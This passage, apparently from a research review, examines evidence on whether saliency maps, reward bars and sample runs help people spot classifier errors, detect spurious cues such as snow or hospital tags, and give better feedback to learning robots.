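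People may also ignore a distortion because the highlighted location doesn't matter for their task. Müller supports this explanation with a quality-control experiment in which participants had to find a target. Misplaced simulated highlights made them do worse than no highlights. An operator who relies on a map to find the robot's target could be misled in the same way.

A map that fits the object well isn't necessarily more useful. Nguyen and colleagues measured how much each map overlapped with an outline of the correct object, and compared this with how often people judged the label correctly. The correlation was 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and close to zero for Grad-CAM on the dog photographs and for Extremal Perturbation on both collections. These figures cover only photographs that the classifier labelled correctly, so they don't show whether a well-placed map helps people catch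 mistakes.

How a map is drawn affects even which object people think it marks. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, showed 90 people Grad-CAM maps in one of three styles: heat maps, contour lines, or masks that show some regions and hide the rest. In each of 60 trials, a participant saw nine versions of one map with different display settings and selected those that captured an outlined object well.

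People accepted more versions as the overlap between map and object increased, but the number rose nearly twice as fast with heat maps and contours as with masks. For one map of a polar bear, a participant who saw heat maps accepted six versions and one who saw masks accepted three. The participant with heat maps appeared to ignore the dimmer areas around the bear. The participant with masks couldn't do this because a mask doesn't show which visible areas are weaker.

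Zhao and colleagues also found that people more readily accepted a map that extended past an object's edges than one that covered too little of the object. An operator who expects to see the bowl highlighted may therefore accept a blob that covers both the bowl and the mug, and overlook the mug. The experiment didn't test this directly, because participants judged only whether a map fitted a given object, not whether a model had made a mistake.

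In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) found that even when highlighting showed how important each word was to the model, features such as a word's length and position affected how important people thought it was. An operator who sees a map over an instruction might therefore give a long word like "microwave" more weight than its highlighting warrants.

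Maps can also distract people from simpler evidence. In the blur task, the model kept its answer whenever it had found no bus or train in the original photograph. When Im and colleagues asked how the model worked, five of the six people without maps mentioned this pattern. Only three of the 24 people who saw Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad maps did. Some people who saw Grad-CAM maps formed their own theories, such as that the model had trouble with vehicles at certain angles. The groups are small, but this difference is much larger than any difference in accuracy. An operator who studies a heat map might likewise watch the arm less closely.

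### Helpful ratings and worse decisions

Ratings of helpfulness did not predict accuracy well in visual question answering, and they were no better in an experiment with text. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) asked 136 people whether answers to questions about short passages were correct. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and believed that an AI had produced them all. Some saw the passage with highlights from integrated gradients or from conservative LRP, another method that traces an answer back to the words of the passage. Others saw highlights made by people, a highlight on the answer only, or no highlights. Further groups worked with written explanations.

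Participants rated the human highlights as more helpful than the computed ones, but accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. The people who saw integrated gradients gave the lowest ratings for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust, yet they had the highest accuracy. Participants who gave higher ratings for helpfulness, satisfaction and trust tended to perform worse.

Highlights can make a wrong answer look right. BERT was asked what title Genghis Khan received after his death. The passage gives the title as "Khagan", but BERT answered that he was the founder of the Yuan dynasty. The highlights included "posthumously declared", the words just before BERT's answer in the passage. These words fit the question well, so a reader who only checks whether the highlights look relevant will probably accept the answer. Pafla and colleagues suggest that people do judge explanations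 this way, by comparing the highlights with their own idea of what is relevant.

The link between high ratings and poor performance doesn't prove that likeable explanations make people careless. Participants rated their trust and satisfaction after judging all eight answers, so those who noticed more mistakes may have given lower ratings for that reason. Pafla and colleagues also acknowledge that distrusting an AI helps when it is wrong half the time. With a more reliable AI, the link might be weaker or even reversed.

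### Can the viewer check the answer?

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In search of verifiability* that explanations often fail because they help people make better decisions only to the extent that people can use them to verify the AI's answer. A saliency map can show which features mattered, but usually not whether the answer is correct. Fok and Weld also set a high standard for success, requiring the person and the AI together to do better than the AI alone.

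Many of the results fit this argument. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, the classifier labelled a bee eater as a lorikeet. A heat map that covers the bird doesn't help people check the label. Three photographs of lorikeets are more useful, because they show a blue and orange pattern that the bee eater doesn't have. On ImageNet as a whole, people shown similar photographs did significantly better than people shown Grad-CAM heat maps.

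The argument also explains why similar photographs didn't help with adversarial images of dogs. The photographs often showed a breed that looked almost identical to the right one, so most people couldn't tell the two apart. People's ability to verify an answer depends on what they can recognise as well as on what the explanation shows.

Verification should be easier when an explanation shows what the AI recognised as well as where it looked. Müller cites six publications that combined saliency maps with this kind of information, for instance by showing other images that the AI treated as similar to the highlighted region. In all six, the combination was more helpful than the map alone, although researchers tend to favour their own method in such comparisons.

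The question-answering experiment is harder to reconcile with a simple version of the argument. Pafla and colleagues expected highlights to help people verify answers, because the answer was always somewhere in the passage and highlights could direct people to the right sentence. But the highlights didn't improve accuracy. One likely reason is that the passages were only 125 to 175 words long, so people without highlights could check the answer just by reading. A map can help only if people find it easier or quicker to verify the answer with the map than without it, and only if they actually check.

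The maps in Folke and colleagues' experiment helped people predict a classifier's mistakes, even though a map can't show what the right label is. The participants may not have needed to verify anything, because they could see what was in the photograph and only had to judge whether the classifier would identify it correctly. This result doesn't refute Fok and Weld's argument, which is about people who rely on an AI's advice to make a decision, but it does mean that the argument shouldn't be applied to every use of a map.

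An operator can check a robot's target more easily than most of these participants could check a dog's breed, because the operator gave the instruction and knows which object they meant. If they asked for the bowl and the map highlights the mug, they can notice the mismatch. They can't use the map in this way to check the relation between two objects, such as "on" or "beside".

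## Can the maps reveal that a system has learned the wrong rule?

A system can give a wrong answer even though its general method is sound. In an example from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), an image classifier mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, and the explanation highlighted the fretboard, which is a sensible feature to use for recognising a guitar. A system can also give right answers for a bad reason. A classifier that identifies animals by the background may label every photograph in its test set correctly, then fail on a photograph of a husky in snow.

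The robot could have the same fault. Suppose the bowl stood on the left in every training demonstration, and the policy learned to fetch whatever is on the left. While the bowl stays there, the operator has no mistake to notice. In these examples, snow and position are false cues, which go with the right answer in the training data but have no real connection with the task. A system's outputs may not reveal that it relies on a false cue, so a map could add more here than it does when the gripper is visibly heading for the mug.

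### Snow behind the wolf

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which all of the wolves and none of the huskies had snow behind them. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course saw ten of the classifier's answers. Eight were right. In the other two, it called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw LIME maps for the same photographs and answered the same questions again.

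| | Before the maps | After the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but no group looked at the photographs a second time without maps. Nearly half of the students had already thought of snow, and others might have thought of it on a second look. The students also did not see a good classifier for comparison, and the maps might have lowered their trust in that too.

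*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, by Colin, Fel and colleagues, repeated the wolf task with separate groups. In each of three rounds, people studied five photographs with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers to seven new ones. The maps appeared only beside the practice photographs, so people had to learn something from them that they could apply to the new ones. Half of the classifier's answers in the examples were wrong, so knowing a wolf from a husky didn't help people predict its answers. The table gives the share of correct predictions for the 242 people in this task, about 30 per group.

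| Map during practice | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% |
| Map made without the classifier | 53.3% | 61.0% | 61.4% |
| Gradient | 53.9% | 69.6% | 73.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 67.4% | 72.8% | 73.2% |
| SmoothGrad | 68.7% | 75.3% | 78.0% |
| Hiding one region at a time | 71.0% | 75.7% | 78.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 77.6% | 85.7% | 84.1% |

Colin and colleagues measure a map's usefulness by dividing accuracy with maps by accuracy without them:

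$$\text{Utility}=\frac{P(\text{correct prediction after practice with maps})}{P(\text{correct prediction after practice without maps})}$$

For Grad-CAM in the last round, this is 84.1/62.9, or about 1.34. Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and the maps made by hiding regions were all significantly better than no map. This is much stronger evidence than the original experiment provided. Even after seeing 15 examples, people without maps did little better than guessing. People with uninformative maps did no better, so the benefit didn't come merely from having something extra to look at.

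### Where the model looked and what it saw there

The fox experiment in the previous section used the same design, but none of the maps helped its 241 participants predict whether a standard network would classify an image as a "kit fox" or a "red fox". People who had practised with Grad-CAM were right 52 to 54% of the time, compared with 59 to 62% for those without maps, though the differences between groups were not significant.

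Colin and colleagues suspect that maps sometimes fail to help because they show which regions a network relied on but not which features it used there. To test this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions looked across the two classes. The more similar the regions were, the less the maps helped. A map's score on a deletion test did not predict how useful it was to people. The study had only three tasks, which differed in many other ways, so the link with similarity is suggestive at best.

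In both wolf experiments, viewers knew that snow doesn't make an animal a wolf, and the snow was separate from the animal in the photograph. They could therefore guess the rule when the map highlighted the snow instead of the animal. Viewers had neither advantage in the fox task, where the highlighted region could be the right place to look and its position didn't show what was wrong.

People would probably miss the error in the robot that fetches whatever is on the left for the same reason. As long as the bowl is on the left, a map that marks the robot's target will mark the bowl. The operator knows the robot shouldn't go by position, but the map can't show position separately from the object.

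### Suspicious maps and undecided people

Even when a map marks the wrong region, people may not act on it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to play quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs with a model's labels and maps, then rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend selling it. These were the median ratings for three of the five models:

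| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most testers said that the background model's maps did not highlight the part they expected, yet their ratings varied widely and some still recommended the model. With integrated gradients, the median rating was the same as for the sound model. Testers rejected the other faulty models more firmly, but mainly because they could see that the labels were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people might rely less on labels in a task they know nothing about.

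The lower ratings with two of the methods suggest that the maps had some influence. But nobody rated the models without maps, so the experiment can't show how much.

A separate test, without participants, suggests that the maps were not the problem. Adebayo and colleagues placed every bird in a training set against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. When shown pictures of only sky or bamboo, the resulting network chose the matching animal 97% of the time. Its maps correctly emphasised the background.

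### Known and unknown false cues

An operator who suspects that a model relies on the background knows what to look for in a map, but a false cue is harder to find when nobody has thought of it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an engineer who has to check a model that detects knee arthritis. She doesn't know that the model relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-rays.

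To study such cases, Adebayo and colleagues built models whose false cue they knew. In one, they pasted a hospital tag onto training X-rays of children's hands, but only in the "pre-puberty" class. They then checked whether the model relied on the tag:

$$\text{score}=P\big(f(x\text{ with tag})=\text{pre-puberty}\;\big|\;f(x)\neq\text{pre-puberty}\big)$$

If a model assigns 100 untagged X-rays to classes other than "pre-puberty", and adding the tag moves 90 of them to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as faulty if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

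They compared the maps of faulty and sound models using the structural similarity index, on which identical pictures score 1. A high score is good in the first row of the table below, but in the other two rows it means that the map could mislead.

| Comparison for the hand X-rays | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model's map of a tagged X-ray, against a map that marks only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
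| Faulty and sound models' maps of an X-ray without a tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Sound model's map of a tagged X-ray, against a map that marks only the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

An engineer who suspects that the system relies on the tag can choose an X-ray that contains one and will probably see the tag highlighted. If she doesn't suspect this, she may look only at X-rays without tags, so the maps can't highlight one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal a visible cue when the user doesn't already suspect it.

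The middle row is weaker support for this conclusion than it may seem. By the paper's rule of thumb, scores of 0.35 to 0.39 mean weak similarity, so three of the methods did produce different maps for the faulty model. But Binder and colleagues showed that noisy maps also score low on this index, whatever the cause of the difference. The better argument is that, in practice, the engineer usually has no sound model for comparison, and an unusual map of an untagged X-ray doesn't point to a tag.

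The methods did poorly on another false cue, a blurred background, even when it was known. Unlike a tag, blur is a property of a whole area, so it is hard to make out separately on a map.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers on the same scale from 1 to 5. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Only some of the participants were told about possible false cues. One group saw only the model's predictions, and the rest also saw SmoothGrad maps, the training images that had most influenced the model, or scores from a method called TCAV. The table shows the median ratings.

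| Shown with the predictions | Sound model, cues not mentioned | Faulty model, cues not mentioned | Sound model, cues mentioned | Faulty model, cues mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The SmoothGrad maps seem to have had some effect, since people who saw them rated the faulty model one point lower than the sound one, while people who saw only predictions did not. But the faulty model's rating was 3, the middle of the scale, so the typical viewer became undecided instead of rejecting the model. Mentioning the possible cues didn't lower that rating further. Only people who knew about the cues and saw TCAV scores rejected the faulty model.

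### A number for a named cue

TCAV comes from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. The user collects pictures that share a concept, such as X-rays with tags, and a set of random pictures. A simple classifier learns to separate the two sets by the activity they produce in one layer of the network. This gives a direction $v$ in which that activity changes when the concept is present. If $h$ is the network's score for a class, the sensitivity of that score to the concept is

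$$S(x)=\nabla h(x)\cdot v$$

where the gradient is taken with respect to the layer's activity. The TCAV score is the share of pictures in the class for which $S(x)$ is positive. If moving towards "tag" raises the pre-puberty score for 90 X-rays out of 100, the TCAV score is 0.9. The viewer gets a number with a name attached and doesn't have to judge what a bright patch means.

But somebody must think of the concept first. Adebayo and colleagues found that the scores for ordinary concepts, such as the wrist, did not reveal that a model was relying on a tag. Anyone who already suspects a tag can add it to some X-rays and count how many answers change, which is how Adebayo and colleagues identified their faulty models. This is a more direct test than reading a map. Maps would be mainly useful for suggesting a cue that nobody had thought of, but the evidence for them is weakest there.

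*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the conclusion about unknown cues, arguing that some explanation methods may be able to detect them. It also proposes a way to compare different types of methods. But its measure evaluates the explanations, so it doesn't show whether people would spot the cue.

Whether a viewer finds an unknown cue also depends on which pictures they inspect. If a tag appears in a fraction $f$ of the X-rays, the chance of seeing at least one among $n$ random maps is

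$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If 2% of the X-rays have a tag, someone who looks at ten randomly chosen maps has an 18% chance of seeing at least one tagged X-ray. To make such features harder to miss, Ribeiro and colleagues tried to choose examples that cover as many important features as possible with little repetition. They tested this on two text classifiers that separate messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. One classifier relied partly on message headers and authors' names. It was right on 94.0% of the original test messages but only 57.3% of new web pages. The other, trained after many such features had been removed, scored 88.6% and 69.0%, so someone choosing by accuracy on the original test alone would have picked the classifier that did worse on new pages.

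People who saw the words that mattered most to each classifier were good at picking the better one, and did much better when a selection method chose the examples than when they were random. This is some evidence that highlights help, although every group had them. The selection method favours features that matter in many examples, so it could miss a rare tag. Ribeiro and colleagues also hadn't worked out how to apply it to images, where there is no simple equivalent of the same word appearing in two texts.

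### A bright cue that the model barely uses

Maps can also wrongly suggest that a model has learned the wrong rule. In the X-ray experiment, maps of models that didn't rely on the tag still partly resembled a map that marks only the tag. An engineer who suspected that a model relied on the tag might see it highlighted and reject a good model.

Kim and colleagues found a similar problem when they asked people to judge which of two cues a network relied on more. They trained networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in pictures with a caption at the bottom. In some training sets, the caption always named the object. In others, the caption was often or always a random word. To find out which cue a network used, they tested it on pictures without captions. If its accuracy stayed high, it had relied mainly on the object.

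Fifty people recruited online each looked at maps from one network. For each class and each of two methods, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, they saw four pictures with maps and rated how important the object and the caption were to the network. They identified the more important cue 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They were very confident roughly as often when wrong as when right. For cabs, every network relied more on the object, but people who saw one network's maps thought the caption mattered more.

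This result shows that the advantages in the wolf task are not enough by themselves. Here too, the two possible cues were known and the caption was clearly separate from the cab. But the viewers had to compare the importance of two regions, which is probably harder than noticing that a map highlights the snow but not the wolf. Printed words also have many sharp edges, which could make them stand out on a map even if the network barely uses them.

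The choice of method may matter too. Whenever one of the two methods pointed people to the right cue, the other did not. Neither method was Grad-CAM, which did best in the wolf task. An operator who doesn't know which method to trust can't find out by comparing their maps.

### Rules that leave nothing to highlight

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* that a classifier with two classes and one glaring false cue is an unusually easy case. They used a network that detected 20 kinds of object and had no planted fault. Their 64 participants, all with a technical background, predicted whether it would detect a cat or a horse in 14 photographs. Before each prediction, they studied 12 similar photographs with the network's results. Half of the participants also saw maps for these examples.

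People with maps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people without them. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra correct prediction per 14 photographs. The network was wrong on 8 of the 14, so someone who always predicted failure would have scored 57.1%. The participants were too optimistic, expecting success about two thirds of the time. Across all groups, they correctly predicted 79% of the network's successes, but only 37% of the cases in which it missed an animal and 47% of those in which it detected one that wasn't there.

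The maps did change what people thought the network was using. Of the features that people with maps named, 84% were ones a map can mark, such as ears and legs, compared with 55% for people without maps. People without maps mentioned the background and colour more often. The maps' influence could be a disadvantage if the fault lies in lighting, contrast or overall colour, because a map can't assign these to particular pixels. Missing evidence is also difficult to show on a map. When the network failed to detect a horse, there was usually little for the map to highlight.

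One example from the study does resemble the wolf in the snow. The network correctly detected a train, but the map marked the rails underneath. In another photograph, it detected a train where there was none, and the map marked lines that looked like rails. Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned to recognise trains by their rails. A viewer can easily suspect this because rails are visibly separate from trains. A photograph of empty rails would be a good test.

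### Clinicians and a biased assistant

Detecting a wrong rule matters most when people rely on the system's advice. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some of the AI models that advised them were deliberately biased, and some of the advice came with image explanations.

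| Advice | Change from the clinicians' unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The biased model therefore reduced accuracy to about 62%, or 64% with explanations. This improvement was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The explanations may have helped a little, but they didn't remove most of the harm. The clinicians were also trying to diagnose a patient, whereas the students in the wolf experiment had been asked directly how the classifier worked. An operator busy with a task may be more like the clinicians.

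### Showing what an agent expects to gain

A system that takes actions may have learned a wrong rule about what those actions lead to. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) studied this with a simple strategy game. At each turn, a software agent had to attack one of four objects. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its allies.

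The agent estimated the future points from each possible attack, with a separate estimate $Q_c$ for each of six types of reward $c$. It then chose the attack $a$ with the highest total in the current situation $s$:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

The explanation could show these estimates as bars. Suppose the agent estimates that attacking a tank would bring 60 points from enemy damage and −10 from damage to a friendly city, while attacking a fort would bring 90 and −70. The totals are 50 and 20, so it attacks the tank. A saliency map might mark the city in both cases, because the city affects the estimates for both attacks. The bars would also show that the agent predicts a much larger loss from city damage if it attacks the fort.

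Anderson and colleagues divided 124 people without AI training into four groups, who saw saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. At each of 14 decisions, people predicted the agent's move and then saw what it did, along with any maps or bars assigned to their group. The researchers scored people's final descriptions of how the agent made decisions. Only people who saw both maps and bars scored significantly higher than people who saw neither (p = 0.005).

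That doesn't prove the maps were necessary. When Anderson and colleagues pooled the groups, people who had seen bars did significantly better than people who hadn't (p = 0.012), but the same comparison for maps wasn't significant (p = 0.086). They don't report a direct test of whether adding maps to the bars helped.

The bars also exposed a fault in what the agent had learned. During training, random moves sometimes made the agent attack its own side, so its estimates of future points included penalties for these accidents. The random moves stopped after training, but the estimates still included the penalties. This was hard to see in the agent's behaviour, because it seemed to attack friendly objects only when it had no other choice. Eight participants noticed the fault, and all eight had seen the bars. If half of the participants saw bars and the bars made no difference, all eight would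 come from that half about once in 256 times. Still, the researchers picked out this difference, along with several others, after reading the answers.

The maps may have helped people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die. Of the 15 people who noticed this, 10 had seen maps, though a split at least that uneven could easily arise by chance.

Better descriptions didn't reliably lead to better predictions. In one situation, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and everyone who had seen only the bars predicted wrongly. Some people with both displays combined the agent's focus on its own health, which the maps showed, with the expected points from the bars. But in three other decisions, the group with both displays did worst and the group with neither did best. Some participants complained that there was too much to take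 in, and people with both displays ran out of time more often than the other three groups combined.

For the robot at the table, reward bars could help show whether the policy is treating a mug as a target to pick up or an obstacle to avoid knocking over. But a policy trained only to copy demonstrations has no estimates of future reward to display. If the operator suspects that the robot fetches whatever is on the left, the best check is to move the bowl to the right and see where the arm goes.

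## Do people give better feedback after seeing a map?

An operator who notices the robot's mistake still has to give it useful feedback, such as saying "no, the white bowl", pushing the arm away from the mug, or recording a new demonstration. A map could improve this feedback by showing what went wrong, even if the operator would have noticed the mistake anyway. It could also make the feedback worse if the operator corrects a fault that the map seems to show but the robot doesn't have.

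### What an experiment has to compare

Suppose one group of people watches the system and gives feedback $F_0$, and another group also sees a map and gives feedback $F_1$. The same learning method $L$ then updates the system with each set of feedback, and $J$ measures how well the updated system does on new tasks. The effect of the map is

$$\Delta=J(L(F_1))-J(L(F_0))$$

If a robot completes 60 of 100 tasks before feedback, 75 after feedback from people who saw only the camera picture, and 80 after feedback from people who also saw a heat map, the map accounts for 5 of the 20 added successes. Both groups should have the same amount of time, because people could use the time they spend reading a map to give more feedback.

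There seems to be no published experiment of this kind with an attention map or an image saliency map, whether for robots, game-playing agents, text labelling or code. Some studies come close. In *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (2021), 20 students taught a simulated learner which squares of a grid were good or bad while seeing a map of the learner's current estimates. But the study compared two kinds of learner and showed the map with both, so it didn't test whether the map improved the teaching. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) found that explanations in words helped people predict what a software agent would do, but the participants didn't go on to teach the agent. In *ViSaRL* (2024) and *Uni-RLHF* (2024), people mark the important regions themselves instead of reading a map produced by the system.

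The gap may exist because research on explainable AI deals with the explanations a system gives people, while research on interactive machine learning deals with the feedback people give the system. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes teaching as an exchange of both, but its survey of 141 papers concentrates on the feedback.

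### Bars beside a prediction

The closest match to the test uses bar charts instead of heat maps. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) asked 36 people recruited online to teach a model to predict whether someone earns more than $80,000 a year. The model used census details such as age, occupation and education. In each round, it selected the case with the least certain prediction, the participant supplied an answer, and the model retrained on it.

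The model adds up a contribution from each detail:

$$s=b+\sum_i w_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of a detail, $w_i$ is its learned weight, and $b$ is a starting value that is negative because most people earn less than $80,000. The model predicts a high income if $s$ is above zero. The explanation showed $b$ and the five largest contributions $w_i x_i$ as coloured bars. If occupation contributes 1.0, education 0.5 and marital status −0.3, and $b$ is −1.6, then $s$ is −0.4 and the model predicts a low income.

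For a model this simple, the bars are exactly what integrated gradients would give with a baseline of zero, because the gradient of $s$ with respect to $x_i$ is $w_i$ everywhere. Doubts about whether heat maps are faithful therefore don't apply here. If the bars didn't help, the reason must be the people, the kind of feedback they could give, or the size of the experiment.

Twelve people answered without seeing the model's prediction, twelve saw the prediction, and twelve saw the prediction with the bars. Each person gave 20 answers to teach an early model, which had learned from two cases, and another 20 to teach a late model, which had learned from about 200.

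| Model | Shown to the participant | Gain in the model's accuracy | Participants' answers that were right | Answers that agreed with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Case only | 13.7 points | 66.7% | 55.0% |
| Early | Case and prediction | 11.7 points | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Early | Case, prediction and bars | 11.8 points | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| Late | Case only | 0.1 points | 54.2% | 47.9% |
| Late | Case and prediction | 0.2 points | 58.8% | 55.8% |
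| Late | Case, prediction and bars | −0.2 points | 55.0% | 60.0% |

The models' gains did not differ significantly between the groups. The early model gained 0.1 points more when people saw the bars than when they saw the prediction alone. With twelve people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The late model provides little evidence either way, because it had almost stopped improving whatever people answered.

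The averages don't show how the bars' effect varied between participants. Compared with seeing only the prediction, seeing the bars seemed to help people who had done well on practice questions give more right answers, but people who had done badly gave fewer and accepted more of the model's wrong predictions. An operator at the robot's table is probably more like the knowledgeable participants, at least on questions about which object they meant. They may know less about why a policy fails, and a map could then lead them to accept a bad explanation.

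The bars had a clearer effect on what people wanted to tell the model. People who saw only the prediction mostly commented on the person's job, while those who saw the bars commented on more of the person's details and often wanted to change how much one of them counted. One wrote "Too much weight put into being married". Others wanted to remove a detail or reverse its effect. Nearly half of the comments contained no usable information, but Ghai and colleagues counted 81 about adjusting weights.

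The model could not use any of these comments, because it learned only from the answers "above" and "below". Someone who thinks the model gives marriage too much weight can't express that by labelling one person's income. The experiment shows that the bars didn't noticeably improve the labels, but not whether the comments would have improved the model. A heat map for a robot could have the same limit. If the operator can only press a stop button, the robot receives the same signal whether the object or the destination was wrong.

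Participants also rated the bars higher when the model's prediction was right than when it was wrong. A learning method could have used those ratings as an extra signal. The bars helped people judge the model's progress. Among people who saw them, average trust on a five-point scale rose from 2.42 for the early model to 2.99 for the late one. The other groups showed no such rise. Trust that follows the model's progress could help a teacher decide when to stop teaching.

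### Watching sample runs

An explanation can improve feedback if it shows people where more teaching is needed. Gu, Croft and Kulić (2024) tested this in *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods*, where 26 people taught a simulated robot to reach goals on a grid. In each round, people steered the robot through five demonstrations, from which it learned a policy. One group then watched five sample runs of the learned policy, while the other went straight on to the next demonstrations. Both groups saw the percentage of squares from which the robot could reach a goal.

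Everyone who watched sample runs taught the robot to reach a goal from every square. In the other group, six people used all ten rounds of demonstrations, and four of them still hadn't managed this. The group with sample runs also needed significantly fewer demonstrations. The study tested feedback after an explanation and found a clear benefit, but the explanation was the robot's behaviour rather than a map.

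The software chose sample runs that included failures in about the same proportion as the full set of simulated runs, rounding the number of failures up. If the robot succeeded in 90% of its simulated runs, five samples should include half a failure, so the teacher saw one. From the samples, one participant realised that the robot was "not going to learn from one side" of the grid, which the percentage did not show. A person who knows that can start the next demonstration on that side. People without the samples sometimes kept improving a path that the robot already knew.

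The sample runs also improved people's understanding. At the end, people who had watched them correctly predicted the robot's next move from 4.0 out of 5 squares on average, compared with 3.3 for the others. But the two groups gave similar ratings for how well they understood the robot and how demanding the task was, so the ratings alone would not have shown the improvement.

The choice of examples seems to matter a lot. Gu and colleagues describe a study by Sena and Howard (2020) in which sample runs improved teaching only when they showed how well the robot's skill carried over to new places. Runs from places that people had already taught, or had chosen themselves, did not significantly help. Heat maps could be similarly unhelpful if an operator studies only those from familiar scenes, since the robot is least likely to need correction in those scenes.

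### Telling people what the robot has not learned

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) ran a similar test with a real robot arm. Twelve people taught it to carry a mug across a table. The arm was supposed to keep the mug upright, stay low, and keep away from a laptop and people. An initial set of demonstrations left one of these aims unclear, so participants gave three more to clarify it.

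Each participant worked under three conditions. The robot either just asked for demonstrations, replayed a movement it had learned and then asked, or named the aim it was uncertain about, for example by saying that it was uncertain how to handle the laptop. Nobody saw a heat map. The change in score below is normalised by the range of possible results, so 0.02 is about 2% of that range.

| Before the new demonstrations | Change in the robot's score | Workload rating | Average length of a demonstration | People who preferred it |
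|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | −0.018 | 28.1 | 17.3 s | 2 |
| Replay of a learned movement | −0.016 | 28.3 | 14.6 s | 5 |
| Statement of the unclear aim | +0.021 | 25.6 | 16.6 s | 5 |

The score was significantly better after the statement than in either of the other conditions, which suggests that the statement helped the robot. Workload, demonstration length and people's preferences did not differ significantly.

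The result depends on how the software learned from the demonstrations, however. It assumed that the probability of a person demonstrating a movement $\tau$ follows

$$P(\tau)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_i\beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

where $\phi_i(\tau)$ measures how well the movement meets aim $i$, $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about that aim, and $\beta_i$ is how carefully they demonstrated it. If $\beta_i$ is zero for the laptop, $\theta_i$ drops out of the formula. The demonstrations then give no information about whether the person cares about the laptop. After naming the laptop, the software assumed that people had concentrated on it and gave it a high $\beta_i$ in the new demonstrations. In the other two conditions it had no reason to assume this, so it gave every aim the same weight.

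The statement could therefore have worked by changing the demonstrations or by changing what the software did with them. Merker and colleagues also trained the robot on the demonstrations that followed the statement without the special weighting, and the change in score was −0.017. If $L$ is ordinary learning and $L'$ is learning with the special weighting, the advantage of the statement over a plain request splits into two parts:

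$$\underbrace{J(L'(F_1))-J(L(F_1))}_{0.038}+\underbrace{J(L(F_1))-J(L(F_0))}_{0.001}=0.039$$

By this calculation, nearly all of the advantage came from the weighting. When the software applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant, though they still slightly favoured the statement. This is weak evidence that people gave better demonstrations, but better evidence that feedback becomes more useful when the software has information about what the feedback refers to.

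A heat map would be less helpful in this respect. If an operator sees a mug highlighted on the map and then demonstrates the task again, they may be correcting the target, the route around the mug, or nothing in particular. The software can record that they saw the map, but not what they concluded from it.

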